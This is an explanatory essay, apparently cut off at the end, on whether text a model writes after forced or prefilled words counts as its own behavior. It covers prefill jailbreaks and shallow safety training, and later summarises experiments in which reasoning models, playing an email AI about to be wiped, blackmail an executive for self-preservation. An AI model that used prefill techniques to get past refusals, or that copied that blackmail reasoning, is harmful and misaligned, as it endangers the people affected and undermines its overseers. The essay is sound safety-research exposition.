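# Does a Forced Completion Count as the Model's Own Behavior?

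## What it means to force a model's words

A forced completion is a piece of text attributed to a language model in which someone else chose some of the words and the model wrote the rest. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contains a harmless example. A developer asks for the Latin word for ant and offers three options: (A) Apoidea, (B) Rhopalocera and (C) Formicidae. The developer also writes the opening of the reply, and the model adds a single letter. With the forced words in bold, the reply reads:

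**The answer is (** C

Here the bold words are the forced text and the letter is the continuation, and few people would hesitate to call the letter the model's answer. Harder cases have the same structure. A safety tester might write the first sentence of an agreement to do something dangerous, or several pages of invented misconduct, and let the model continue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes such insertions as common in safety evaluations and in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. If the continuation is harmful, the tester may have learned something about the model, or the harm may come mostly from the text the tester wrote. Telling which requires knowing how a model produces text.

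### Tokens, turns and rereading

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks a token, either by taking the most probable or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. The software adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in this form (the bar means "given"):

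P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Token forcing means fixing a model's output tokens instead of sampling them. This is possible because computing the token probabilities and picking a token are separate steps. Software that can sample a token can also insert a chosen one, and on the next run the model takes the inserted token as input exactly as it would a sampled one.

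A conversation also reaches the model as one flat sequence. Lambert explains that a chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark its role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person's messages, and assistant for the model's replies. To get a reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model produces tokens until it produces the one that closes the turn. Anyone who wants to force the start of the reply puts text directly after the opening marker. The model then "treats this injected text as previously generated content" (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Prefilling Attack*).

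A model has little basis for distinguishing forced words from words it wrote. Its earlier words come back as input in the same sequence as the user's, with no separate record of having written them. By default, developers using Anthropic's interface must resend the full conversation with every request, and Anthropic tells them they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Many systems store intermediate calculations to save time, but in a standard model those calculations depend only on the tokens, so they are the same whether a word was forced or sampled. A forced word may fit its context less well, however, and the model can compute how improbable a word is regardless of who put it there.

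The probabilities come from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" for a model that has learned only to predict how documents such as books, code and forum conversations continue. In post-training, developers train the model further on dialogues to make its replies more helpful and less harmful. Lambert shows the difference by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

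Marks and colleagues call the speaker of such tidy replies the Assistant, and regard it as a character whose lines the model writes, distinct from the model itself. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training typically adjusts only this character's lines. Forced text therefore appears in the turn that post-training has shaped.

### Four practices

**Starting a reply** is the most familiar practice, and most of its uses are routine. A developer who begins the model's reply with an opening brace gets only a JSON record, with no introductory sentence for another program to strip out. An older Anthropic guide recommended this, and also suggested starting a reply with a bracketed name, such as Sherlock Holmes, to keep the model in a role late in a long conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists other uses, including resuming a reply that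 broke off and avoiding needless refusals.

Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique for grading multiple-choice tests. A quick way to grade such a test is to look only at the first token of the reply, but a model may open with "I believe", or with an "A" that is just the indefinite article. When any token in the vocabulary could count as the model's choice, adding a short forced phrase before the answer raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 2.2% to 96.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from fixing the format of the answer, not from improving the model's knowledge of science. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, the same model scored 97.1% without a forced phrase and 98.3% with one.

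The technique was borrowed from safety research, where an attacker forces an opening that sounds like agreement to get past a refusal. Auditors use it too. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviors in models, lets an auditing agent choose how a reply begins. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues used forced openings to get a model to reveal a secret word in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). The tool in *AuditBench* returns the forced text and the continuation joined together, while Anthropic's interface returns only the continuation, so a transcript may not show where the forced text ends.

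Anthropic stopped accepting forced openings with its Claude 4.6 models, and a request that contains one now produces an error on its newest models. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can still place text after the opening marker.

**Writing part of the reasoning** is possible because many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is made of tokens like any other text. *s1* (2025) introduced a harmless version called budget forcing, in which software either cuts the reasoning off early or appends the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so that it continues. The extra reasoning often corrected mistakes, and accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%. The effect of a forced word depends on how the model was trained. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes the same intervention on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, after it was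 trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens on its reasoning. With "Wait" appended, the model used more tokens but did not recover the benefit of thinking longer.

Wang and colleagues use forcing for a different purpose, to test whether models detect it. They take a model that reliably prefers indie games to blockbuster games, insert reasoning that favours blockbusters, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model finish. In another condition, they instead force roughly the first 25 words of the visible reply.

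**Inventing an earlier turn** means changing the conversation history but letting the model write its current reply freely. In the games example, the researchers insert a complete past reply in favor of blockbusters, add a user message asking for a final answer, and let the model write the next turn. Marks and colleagues recall a benign use from 2021, when Askell and others made a base model act as an assistant by showing it fourteen earlier conversations in which the Assistant had been helpful. Safety testers also use invented turns in continuation tests, which place a model partway through misconduct to see whether it continues. Current Claude models still accept earlier assistant turns written by a developer.

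Sources use the word "prefill" differently. Wang and colleagues apply it to forced text in the reasoning, at the start of a reply or in an earlier turn. Anthropic's documentation reserves it for an assistant message at the end of the request. The broader sense is more useful for questions about behavior.

**Fixing a whole answer to read off its probability** differs from the other practices in that the model writes nothing. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions with three options each, supplies the model with each option in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

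log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice, after a correction that keeps short options from winning merely because they are short. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing. Its main advantage is that it takes less computation. As *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains, the model can score a fixed answer in one pass, while free generation needs a pass for every token. The procedure requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* used written answers for closed models. The score shows how the model ranks the options it was given, even though it might never have written any of them.

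### What forcing does to the probabilities

Whenever a model continues from forced text, a short identity separates the contribution of the person from that of the model. Call the opening stretch of the reply the prefix and everything before it the prompt. Then

P(prefix and continuation | prompt) = P(prefix | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, prefix)

In ordinary use, the model determines both factors. Forcing the prefix sets the first factor to 1, because the prefix appears however improbable the model made it. The second factor doesn't change, and it is the only one that a forced-prefix test can measure.

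Suppose that a model has a 0.0001 probability of opening its reply to a harmful request with a certain sentence of agreement, and that a harmful continuation follows that sentence 60% of the time. A tester who forces the sentence in 1,000 trials will see about 600 harmful replies and report a rate of 60%. Without forcing, this path adds 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000, to the model's rate of harmful replies. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of 10,000, which is 1 divided by the probability of the opening sentence.

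The total unforced rate could be higher than 6 in 100,000, because other openings may lead to the same harm. To get the full rate, multiply the probability of each opening the model might write by the probability that harm follows it, then add up the results. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can at least calculate how likely the model is to write one particular prefix itself, by scoring the prefix as if it were a fixed answer. Testers usually can't do this with a closed model.

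Every long passage has a small probability, so a small probability does not by itself show that a prefix is odd for the model. If the model would have chosen each of 25 tokens with probability 0.7, their joint probability is 0.7²⁵, or about 0.00013. That is close to the figure in the invented example, but this passage is just one of very many ways the model might have put things. Checking the probability of each token helps distinguish an odd prefix from one that is merely long.

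### Surprise, entropy and the model's own text

The surprise of a token measures how improbable the token was to the model, given everything before it:

S = −log P(token | everything before it)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Each token in the passage of 25 has a surprise of about 0.36 nats, whereas a single token of probability 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.2. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before anyone picks it. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and pᵥ is the probability of v:

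H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy H is then about 0.33 nats. The surprise S is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one, and if the model samples many times, the average surprise is also about 0.33. G. and Lindsey use the general fact that the expected surprise on a model's own samples equals the entropy. They measure how far a token departs from expectation as (S − H)/H, which is about 6 for the unlikely token here. Sampling will produce that token one time in ten, so a single such token proves little, but a long run of them suggests that the model didn't sample the words itself.

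Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has terms for this contrast. Text is on-policy if the model produced it, or plausibly would have, in that context, and off-policy if it would not have. Lambert notes that the textbook definition requires on-policy data to come from exactly the current version of the model, but researchers who tune models on human preferences often also count text from a slightly earlier version.

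Forced text can be on-policy. G. and Lindsey took openings such as "Haggis is" from a model's own answers to a request to describe haggis. After that same request, the opening is on-policy even if an experimenter typed it in. After a request to think of any food and explain its interest, the same opening is off-policy, because the model would most likely have chosen another food. The words and their original author are the same in both cases, but the words fit the second context less well. An experimenter therefore has to ask how far a prefix is from what the model would have written there, as well as whether it was forced.

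Any forced completion raises three separate questions: whether it is evidence of the model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances; whether it is evidence of what the model knows; and who is responsible for it. The answers differ even in the ant example. The letter C is fair evidence that the model knows the Latin name, though a blind guess among three options would be right a third of the time. It is no evidence that the model tends to begin its replies with "The answer is (", because the developer chose those words. If the letter had been wrong and had ended up in a textbook, the developer, Anthropic and whoever copied it without checking might each have had some responsibility for the error.

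## The view that the continuation is the model's own behavior

On one view, whatever a model writes after forced text is the model's own behavior. Its proponents treat a model as a rule that assigns next-token probabilities to any context, and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, completely determine that rule. Forcing a prefix changes the context but not the weights, so the continuation comes from the weights just as any other output does.

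The model does not choose the user's message either, yet nobody thinks that its reply therefore belongs to the user. A closer comparison is a model that, sampling freely, happens to open its reply with the same sentence a tester would have forced. The probability of each continuation, the second factor in the identity given earlier, is the same in both cases. If a harmful paragraph after the sampled sentence counts as the model's behavior, it is hard to explain why the same paragraph would not count if a person had typed the sentence.

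If every continuation counts, a safe model must behave well from any starting point, including one where its own reply has already gone wrong. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, apply roughly this standard to safety training. They call the training deep if the model can recover from a harmful opening, and shallow if the training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Bad openings can occur without an attacker, because sampling is random and a widely used model writes many replies.

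### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found shallow safety training in two families of open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran these answers through each safety-trained model and its base model, and compared the predictions of the two at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a request x and position k of the answer y is

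D(k) = Σ P_safe(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [P_safe(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)]

The sum again runs over the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so the safety-trained model differed from its base model in how it began a response but largely matched it once a harmful answer was under way.

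Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. Forcing a similar opening made even base models look safe. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote its own opening, and to 2.1% when the researchers forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

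The paper attributes the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example replies do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model samples, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer and so receives almost no penalty for what it would write there. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to 0 and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1, so that the model would never give the harmful answer in ordinary use but would always give it once that first token was forced.

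As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recoveries. They built 256 examples from harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time the model saw only the request and the refusal; otherwise, the refusal came abruptly after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The researchers mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. Afterwards they forced harmful openings of several lengths and had GPT-4 judge the results:

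| Forced tokens | Harmful results, original model | Harmful results, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also grew at later positions. Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's replies 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

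### Recovery at greater depth

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that ordinary safety training cannot produce such recoveries, however well developers carry it out. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the direction of weight change that would make the chosen token more likely. If the early tokens already settle whether the reply is harmful, later tokens do not affect hₜ. The covariance is then zero, and the objective does not move the model's later predictions away from those of the base model.

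The proof depends on that condition. When the harm is not yet settled because the model could still turn back, there is some signal, weighted by how often the model's own sampling reaches such a point. Real models also use the same weights at every position, so training on openings can change later text as a side effect. Still, the theorem fits the measurements, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the same concentration of changes in early positions.

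Young proposes adding a penalty that applies whenever the model, placed after a harmful prefix, fails to start turning back. Past the point where harm is settled, the effect is a simple shift in the log-odds of recovery:

P(recovery) = σ(log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of turning back at that token, β is the strength of the penalty, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. With p₀ = 0.01 and β = 5, the chance of turning back rises from 1% to about 60%. If the penalty starts at that strength but shrinks by 1% with each token, the chance at the hundredth token is about 6%. The protection's reach into a reply therefore depends on how the developer spreads the penalty across tokens.

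The protection fades in tests with long prefixes. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and forced other models to continue from various points in them. They counted a recovery if a standard refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed course without such a phrase counted as failing. Most models that refused nearly everything at the start of a reply refused less than 10% of the time after 25 forced tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025 that did better than most, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Models trained on recoveries kept refusing after longer prefixes, but only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

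Better safety training can reach further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method and measures how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method, and the models were also more robust to forced openings.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to recover from a bad start. They began the model's written reasoning with text from another model, unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. They rewarded only a good final answer, so the model had to learn to abandon both kinds of bad start. The weight updates used only the tokens after the forced text. The method raised safety scores by 21.0% on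 jailbreak prompts that contained no forced text, which suggests that the models had learned more than to spot an inserted passage. It also reduced needless refusals, and the gains survived repeated attempts to reset the reasoning to an unsafe start. *AdvChain* (2025) found that small errors in reasoning tend to grow into larger ones, and it trains models on a similar principle.

Training models to recover from forced openings helps, but developers have not yet produced a model that recovers from every starting point. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports that forced openings work against all major current models with public weights.

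### Masks, mimics and finks

Someone who holds that continuations are the model's own behavior will take these failures to show what the models are disposed to do. Philosophers have long disputed when such an inference is sound. On the traditional account, the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way on receiving the stimulus. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would break when struck. On this account, testing a model's dispositions requires only forcing an opening and reading the result.

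The account fails in several kinds of cases. C. B. Martin published one in 1994, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) retells it. A dead wire is attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead now. Run in reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead just as someone touches it. A disposition is finkish if testing for it would remove it, and a thing lacks a disposition finkishly if the test would produce it, as with the dead wire.

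Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, describes two further cases in which the object need not change. A fragile glass cup has packing inside that stops it from deforming, so it would survive a blow. The cup is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but an angel has resolved to shatter it if anyone drops it. Its breaking would mimic a fragility it does not have. In both cases, something outside the object determines the result.

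Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, repaired the simple analysis to handle finks. On his version, a thing has a disposition if it already has some intrinsic property, one that doesn't depend on its surroundings, that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the thing kept the property for long enough. The property must also be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Lewis illustrates why the property must be intrinsic with Willie, a weak and peaceable man whose very large brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. The disposition responsible for that harm belongs to the brother.

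This analysis is the best philosophical support for the view that the continuation is the model's own. The weights are intrinsic to the model, exist before the test and stay the same throughout it. Together with the forced prefix, they cause the continuation. Forcing is therefore not an electro-fink, at least if "the model" means the weights and not the temporary calculations that a prefix starts. A model that continues a harmful opening really is disposed to continue openings of that kind.

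The analysis does not settle whether the model is also disposed to help with a harmful request that comes without an opening. There are two ways to connect the two dispositions, with different consequences for the evidence.

### Uncovering a disposition or imitating one

Refusal training may block the base model's disposition to answer harmful requests without removing it, as packing keeps a fragile cup from breaking. Forcing the start of a response would then bypass the refusal, and the continuation should resemble what the base model would write. Any opening that gets past the refusal should be enough, even one with nothing harmful in it, and other ways of getting past the refusal should produce the same behavior.

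Much of the evidence from Qi and colleagues fits this account. Safety-trained and base models made similar predictions deep in a harmful answer. The rate of harmful results from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose steeply over the first forced tokens, then levelled off at 57.0%, somewhat below the base model's ordinary rate of 68.6%, as one would expect if the first few tokens had removed most of the effect of safety training. Varying the sampling settings, without forcing any words, also produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests. In another test, six small weight updates on harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a short, neutral phrase at the start of a model's reasoning was enough to produce unsafe answers.

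Alternatively, the tester may be supplying the harm through the forced text, and the model may be continuing in the manner of whoever wrote it. If so, the continuation should depend more on the prefix than on the model, and substituting a prefix by a different author should move the continuation toward that author's behavior. Forcing should also be able to imitate good dispositions as easily as bad ones.

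A base model that refuses after a forced apology has not become cautious, and few people would say it has a disposition to refuse. Peng and colleagues swapped the openings of reasoning between models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The largest model normally answered safely 72.2% of the time and the smallest 14.0%. When the largest began from the first 200 words of the smallest model's reasoning, its score fell to 35.1%. In the reverse swap, the smallest model's score rose to 51.1%. Forcing each model to start from its own reasoning made little difference (74.4% and 13.3%), so the effect came from the content of the inserted words and not from the insertion itself.

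Qwen3-4B, a model from outside the family, had a safety score of 95.2% with no forced text, 76.7% with the smallest model's reasoning inserted, and 84.4% with the largest model's. In both cases the inserted text moved the score toward that of the model that wrote it, but Qwen3-4B remained much safer than either of those models, so its own weights still mattered a good deal.

Neither comparison fits perfectly. Johnston's packing lies outside the cup, whereas refusal training alters the model's weights. A separate filter that blocks harmful replies before they reach the user would be a mask in his exact sense. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues that nothing intrinsic to an object can act as a fink or an antidote (another word for a mask) to its dispositions. If that is right, refusal training removes the disposition to comply with harmful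 requests rather than masking it, and leaves a narrower disposition to comply only after certain openings. Lewis, by contrast, allows that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, although in his example one of them disappears when the test begins, whereas a refusal does not erase the weights that can produce the harmful answer.

The angel is also a poor comparison for the tester, because she breaks the chalice herself, while the tester writes only the opening. The tester is responsible for harm already in the forced text, as Willie's brother is responsible for the danger around Willie. But harm that appears only in the continuation depends on the model's weights, and a model with different weights might have changed course at the same point.

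In one respect, the forced text itself is the better candidate for a mask. Zhang and colleagues interrupted harmful continuations and inserted the tokens that mark the start of an assistant turn. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of forced harmful text. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at those inserted tokens, and it separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, including models that seldom refused in their output. On this evidence, the disposition to refuse survives the forced opening, which comes from outside the model and blocks refusal as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. However, the inserted marker is also a new stimulus. It prompts the model to begin a fresh reply, which is the situation safety training prepared it for best, so a refusal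 there doesn't show that the model was about to stop by itself.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unsafe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes terms such as "fragile" from descriptions that state the stimulus, such as "disposed to break when struck". Like "fragile", "unsafe" doesn't state a stimulus. A model can be disposed to refuse a plain harmful request and also disposed to continue a harmful answer already under way, and forcing is direct evidence only of the second disposition. The mask and mimic accounts disagree about what that disposition implies about the first. The mask account explains more about the models that Qi and colleagues tested, because those models also gave harmful answers when nobody had written any part of the answer for them. The results with swapped reasoning show that a single forced prefix can still badly misrepresent the extent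 of a particular model's own tendencies.

### Does every model have every disposition?

Suppose a tester forces all but the last word of a harmful answer, and the model supplies that word. Or suppose the tester asks for a poem but forces the first half of a bus timetable, and the model continues the timetable. Almost any text is a likely continuation of some prefix. If whatever follows a prefix reveals a disposition, then every model seems disposed to write everything, and calling one model harmful doesn't distinguish it from any other.

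Part of the answer is to count only what the continuation adds. A model that completes the final word of someone else's instructions has contributed very little to them. The rest of the answer is that dispositions come in degrees. A steel bar is not fragile, even though it will break under enough force. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), argue that analyses resting on a single conditional have trouble with comparisons, such as one glass being more fragile than another, and with what they call Achilles' heels, where a sturdy object has one weak spot. They propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. A model that fails after one peculiar opening out of thousands is like the sturdy object with one weak spot. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*,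 accepts the general approach but argues that each case must be maximally specific. For a language model, this would mean specifying the exact tokens of the context and anything else that affects the output.

The amount of forcing that a model needs is one natural scale. A tester can count forced tokens, as the experiments above do, but five bizarre tokens may push a model further than fifty ordinary ones. Surprise is a better unit. An opening with a total surprise of 3 nats has a probability of about 5%, so a model that turns harmful after it is close to harm in ordinary use. At 30 nats the probability is about 1 in 10 trillion. Because any long passage accumulates surprise, the fairer figure is the excess over entropy, added up over the forced tokens:

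E = Σ (Sₜ − Hₜ)

This sum averages zero on text the model samples itself. A model that produces harmful continuations when E is near zero is more disposed to harm than one that does so only when E is very large, even though some prefix elicits harmful continuations from both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Manley and Wasserman's way of grading dispositions leaves it unclear how to weight the cases or compare proportions of infinite sets. For a language model, only the weighting is a problem, because a finite vocabulary and a limited context length make the number of possible prefixes finite. Counting every prefix equally would average over mostly gibberish. Weighting prefixes by the model's own probabilities gives the rate of harm in unforced use, and weighting them by what attackers try gives something closer to the figures in safety tests. Someone who calls a model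 "disposed to harm" has to specify which of these they mean, though some comparisons give the same result under both. The Llama model trained on recoveries did better than the original after 5, 10, 20 and 40 forced tokens, and also when the attack changed only the sampling settings, where harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

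## The view that forced text takes the model outside its normal behavior

A second view is that forced completions deserve less weight because the forced words put the model in a state it hardly ever reaches in ordinary use, and its behavior there may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Most of the openings that safety researchers force are so unlikely that they would count for almost nothing if a tester weighted prefixes by the model's own probabilities. The model still produces the completion itself, but the completion shows little about how often the model would reach that state without forcing.

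Part of the argument is that on-policy training teaches a model only at the points its own reasoning reaches, as *Thinking Seeds* (2026), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, points out. Qi and colleagues argued much the same about refusals. At points the model's reasoning doesn't reach, its behavior depends on how the weights happen to generalize. G. and Lindsey say that a prefill of desirable reasoning leaves a model in an "unfamiliar state". If they are right, good behavior after a good prefill is as doubtful a guide to the model's normal behavior as bad behavior after a bad one.

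Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a related point about evaluation in general. Testing a model on fixed answers from a dataset can miss errors that appear only when the model writes its own, and the possible size of the mismatch depends on how far the two sets of answers differ. The same reasoning applies to forced openings. If harm is scored from 0 to 1 and the model writes the continuation in both cases, then

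|R_own − R_forced| ≤ TV(P_own, P_forced)

Here R_own is the average harm when the model writes its own openings, and R_forced is the average harm when a tester supplies them. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of openings. If a tester always forces one sentence that the model would write one time in 10,000, the distance is 0.9999, so the inequality allows almost any gap in average harm between the test and ordinary use. If the tester draws openings from the model's own replies, the distance is zero. A large distance doesn't prove that the results differ, so an experiment is needed to find out whether they do.

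### Editing a model's reasoning

Researchers have used forced text to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected an assistant model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had a base model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, then let the assistant model continue from there. In one problem, 24% of the people who own a television own at least four. The base model changed this to 20%, and the assistant model carried the error through to a wrong answer.

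When the answer changed, the reasoning had evidently mattered. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model would have reached it regardless of the reasoning. Their score, which rises with the share of answers that changed, was 0.52 for algebra word problems but only 0.07 for easy science questions.

The answer may also stay unchanged because the inserted sentence fits so badly that the model ignores or corrects it, even though a similar thought of its own would have changed the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on decisions with more at stake.

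In the main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the inbox that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it at five o'clock and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. They also studied whistleblowing, which they describe in their scoring guide as reporting someone's misconduct to a higher authority or to an affected person, such as a spouse.

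They then tried to deter the model by inserting a single sentence into its reasoning. The sentence might raise an alternative, a consequence, a doubt or an ethical concern, or it might call for a pause or question the current approach. The off-policy sentences came from three sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them by hand;
- the reasoning of other models;
- the same model's reasoning in a different context.

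The researchers used resampling for the on-policy comparison. They had the model continue many times from the chosen point and kept the sentences that expressed the intended meaning, so the model wrote each new sentence and the researchers only selected it.

The effects of all three kinds of off-policy insertion on blackmail and whistleblowing clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, more consistently in one direction, and for some targets they eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted sentences at the five most influential points in the reasoning or at random ones.

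The researchers also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the new sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shifted | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
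| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored off-policy sentences more often than resampled ones, but in the blackmail scenario they changed its plan nearly as often. The change was not always toward better conduct. In one example, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach moved the model's reasoning from Kyle's passcode to exploiting his affair. An inserted sentence can evidently change a plan without moving the final decision in a consistent direction.

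The model's probabilities don't depend on who typed a sentence, so the advantage of resampling must come from how well the words fit. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to a particular guess the model had just made, while a handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could have gone almost anywhere. The researchers matched sentences by general meaning, so part of the advantage may come from more specific content rather than from familiarity itself.

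Still, the result weakens the case for concluding that reasoning does nothing when editing it has no effect. It is less clear how much this undermines the earlier work. Lanham and colleagues also ran a test in which they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, without inserting any foreign sentences. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order, with algebra again at the top and easy science at the bottom. The differences between tasks are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the inserted mistakes, although the absolute scores might be.

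Mathematics may also be a special case. When Macar and colleagues repeated their comparison on mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones. They suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

Sometimes an intervention has a small effect because the sentence it changes has little influence. The reasoning that led to blackmail often contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Deleting such a line once is a weak test, because the model may make the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped coming back. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and their absence barely changed how often the model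 chose blackmail. Inserting such statements also had little effect, whether they were off-policy or resampled. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence.

### When inserted text takes over

Foreign text can also have far too much effect. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted whole trains of thought into the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some rambled, some contained errors, and some solved a different problem. All three kinds lowered performance. After a passage about a different problem, the models tended to continue with that problem, even though most could identify such a passage as irrelevant when asked separately. The larger models recovered less well than the smaller ones from short irrelevant passages.

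The amount of foreign text and its position probably explain much of the contrast with the blackmail experiments. A single sentence inserted in the middle of a model's reasoning has more of the model's own text to counteract it than a full train of thought about another problem does. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), a study of whether models can build on each other's reasoning, found that models recovered from a distraction much more easily when the experimenters kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning, even though it only restated the problem.

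The same study also found that when the inserted reasoning already contained the correct answer, models often rejected it and gave a wrong one instead. A forced start can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, as well as more compliant.

These findings count against any general claim that off-policy text has little influence. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that its influence differs unpredictably from that of the model's own text. The weaker claim is harder to refute because both large and small effects fit it. To be useful, it needs an explanation of why a model would continue text it would not have started.

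### Finishing the sentence

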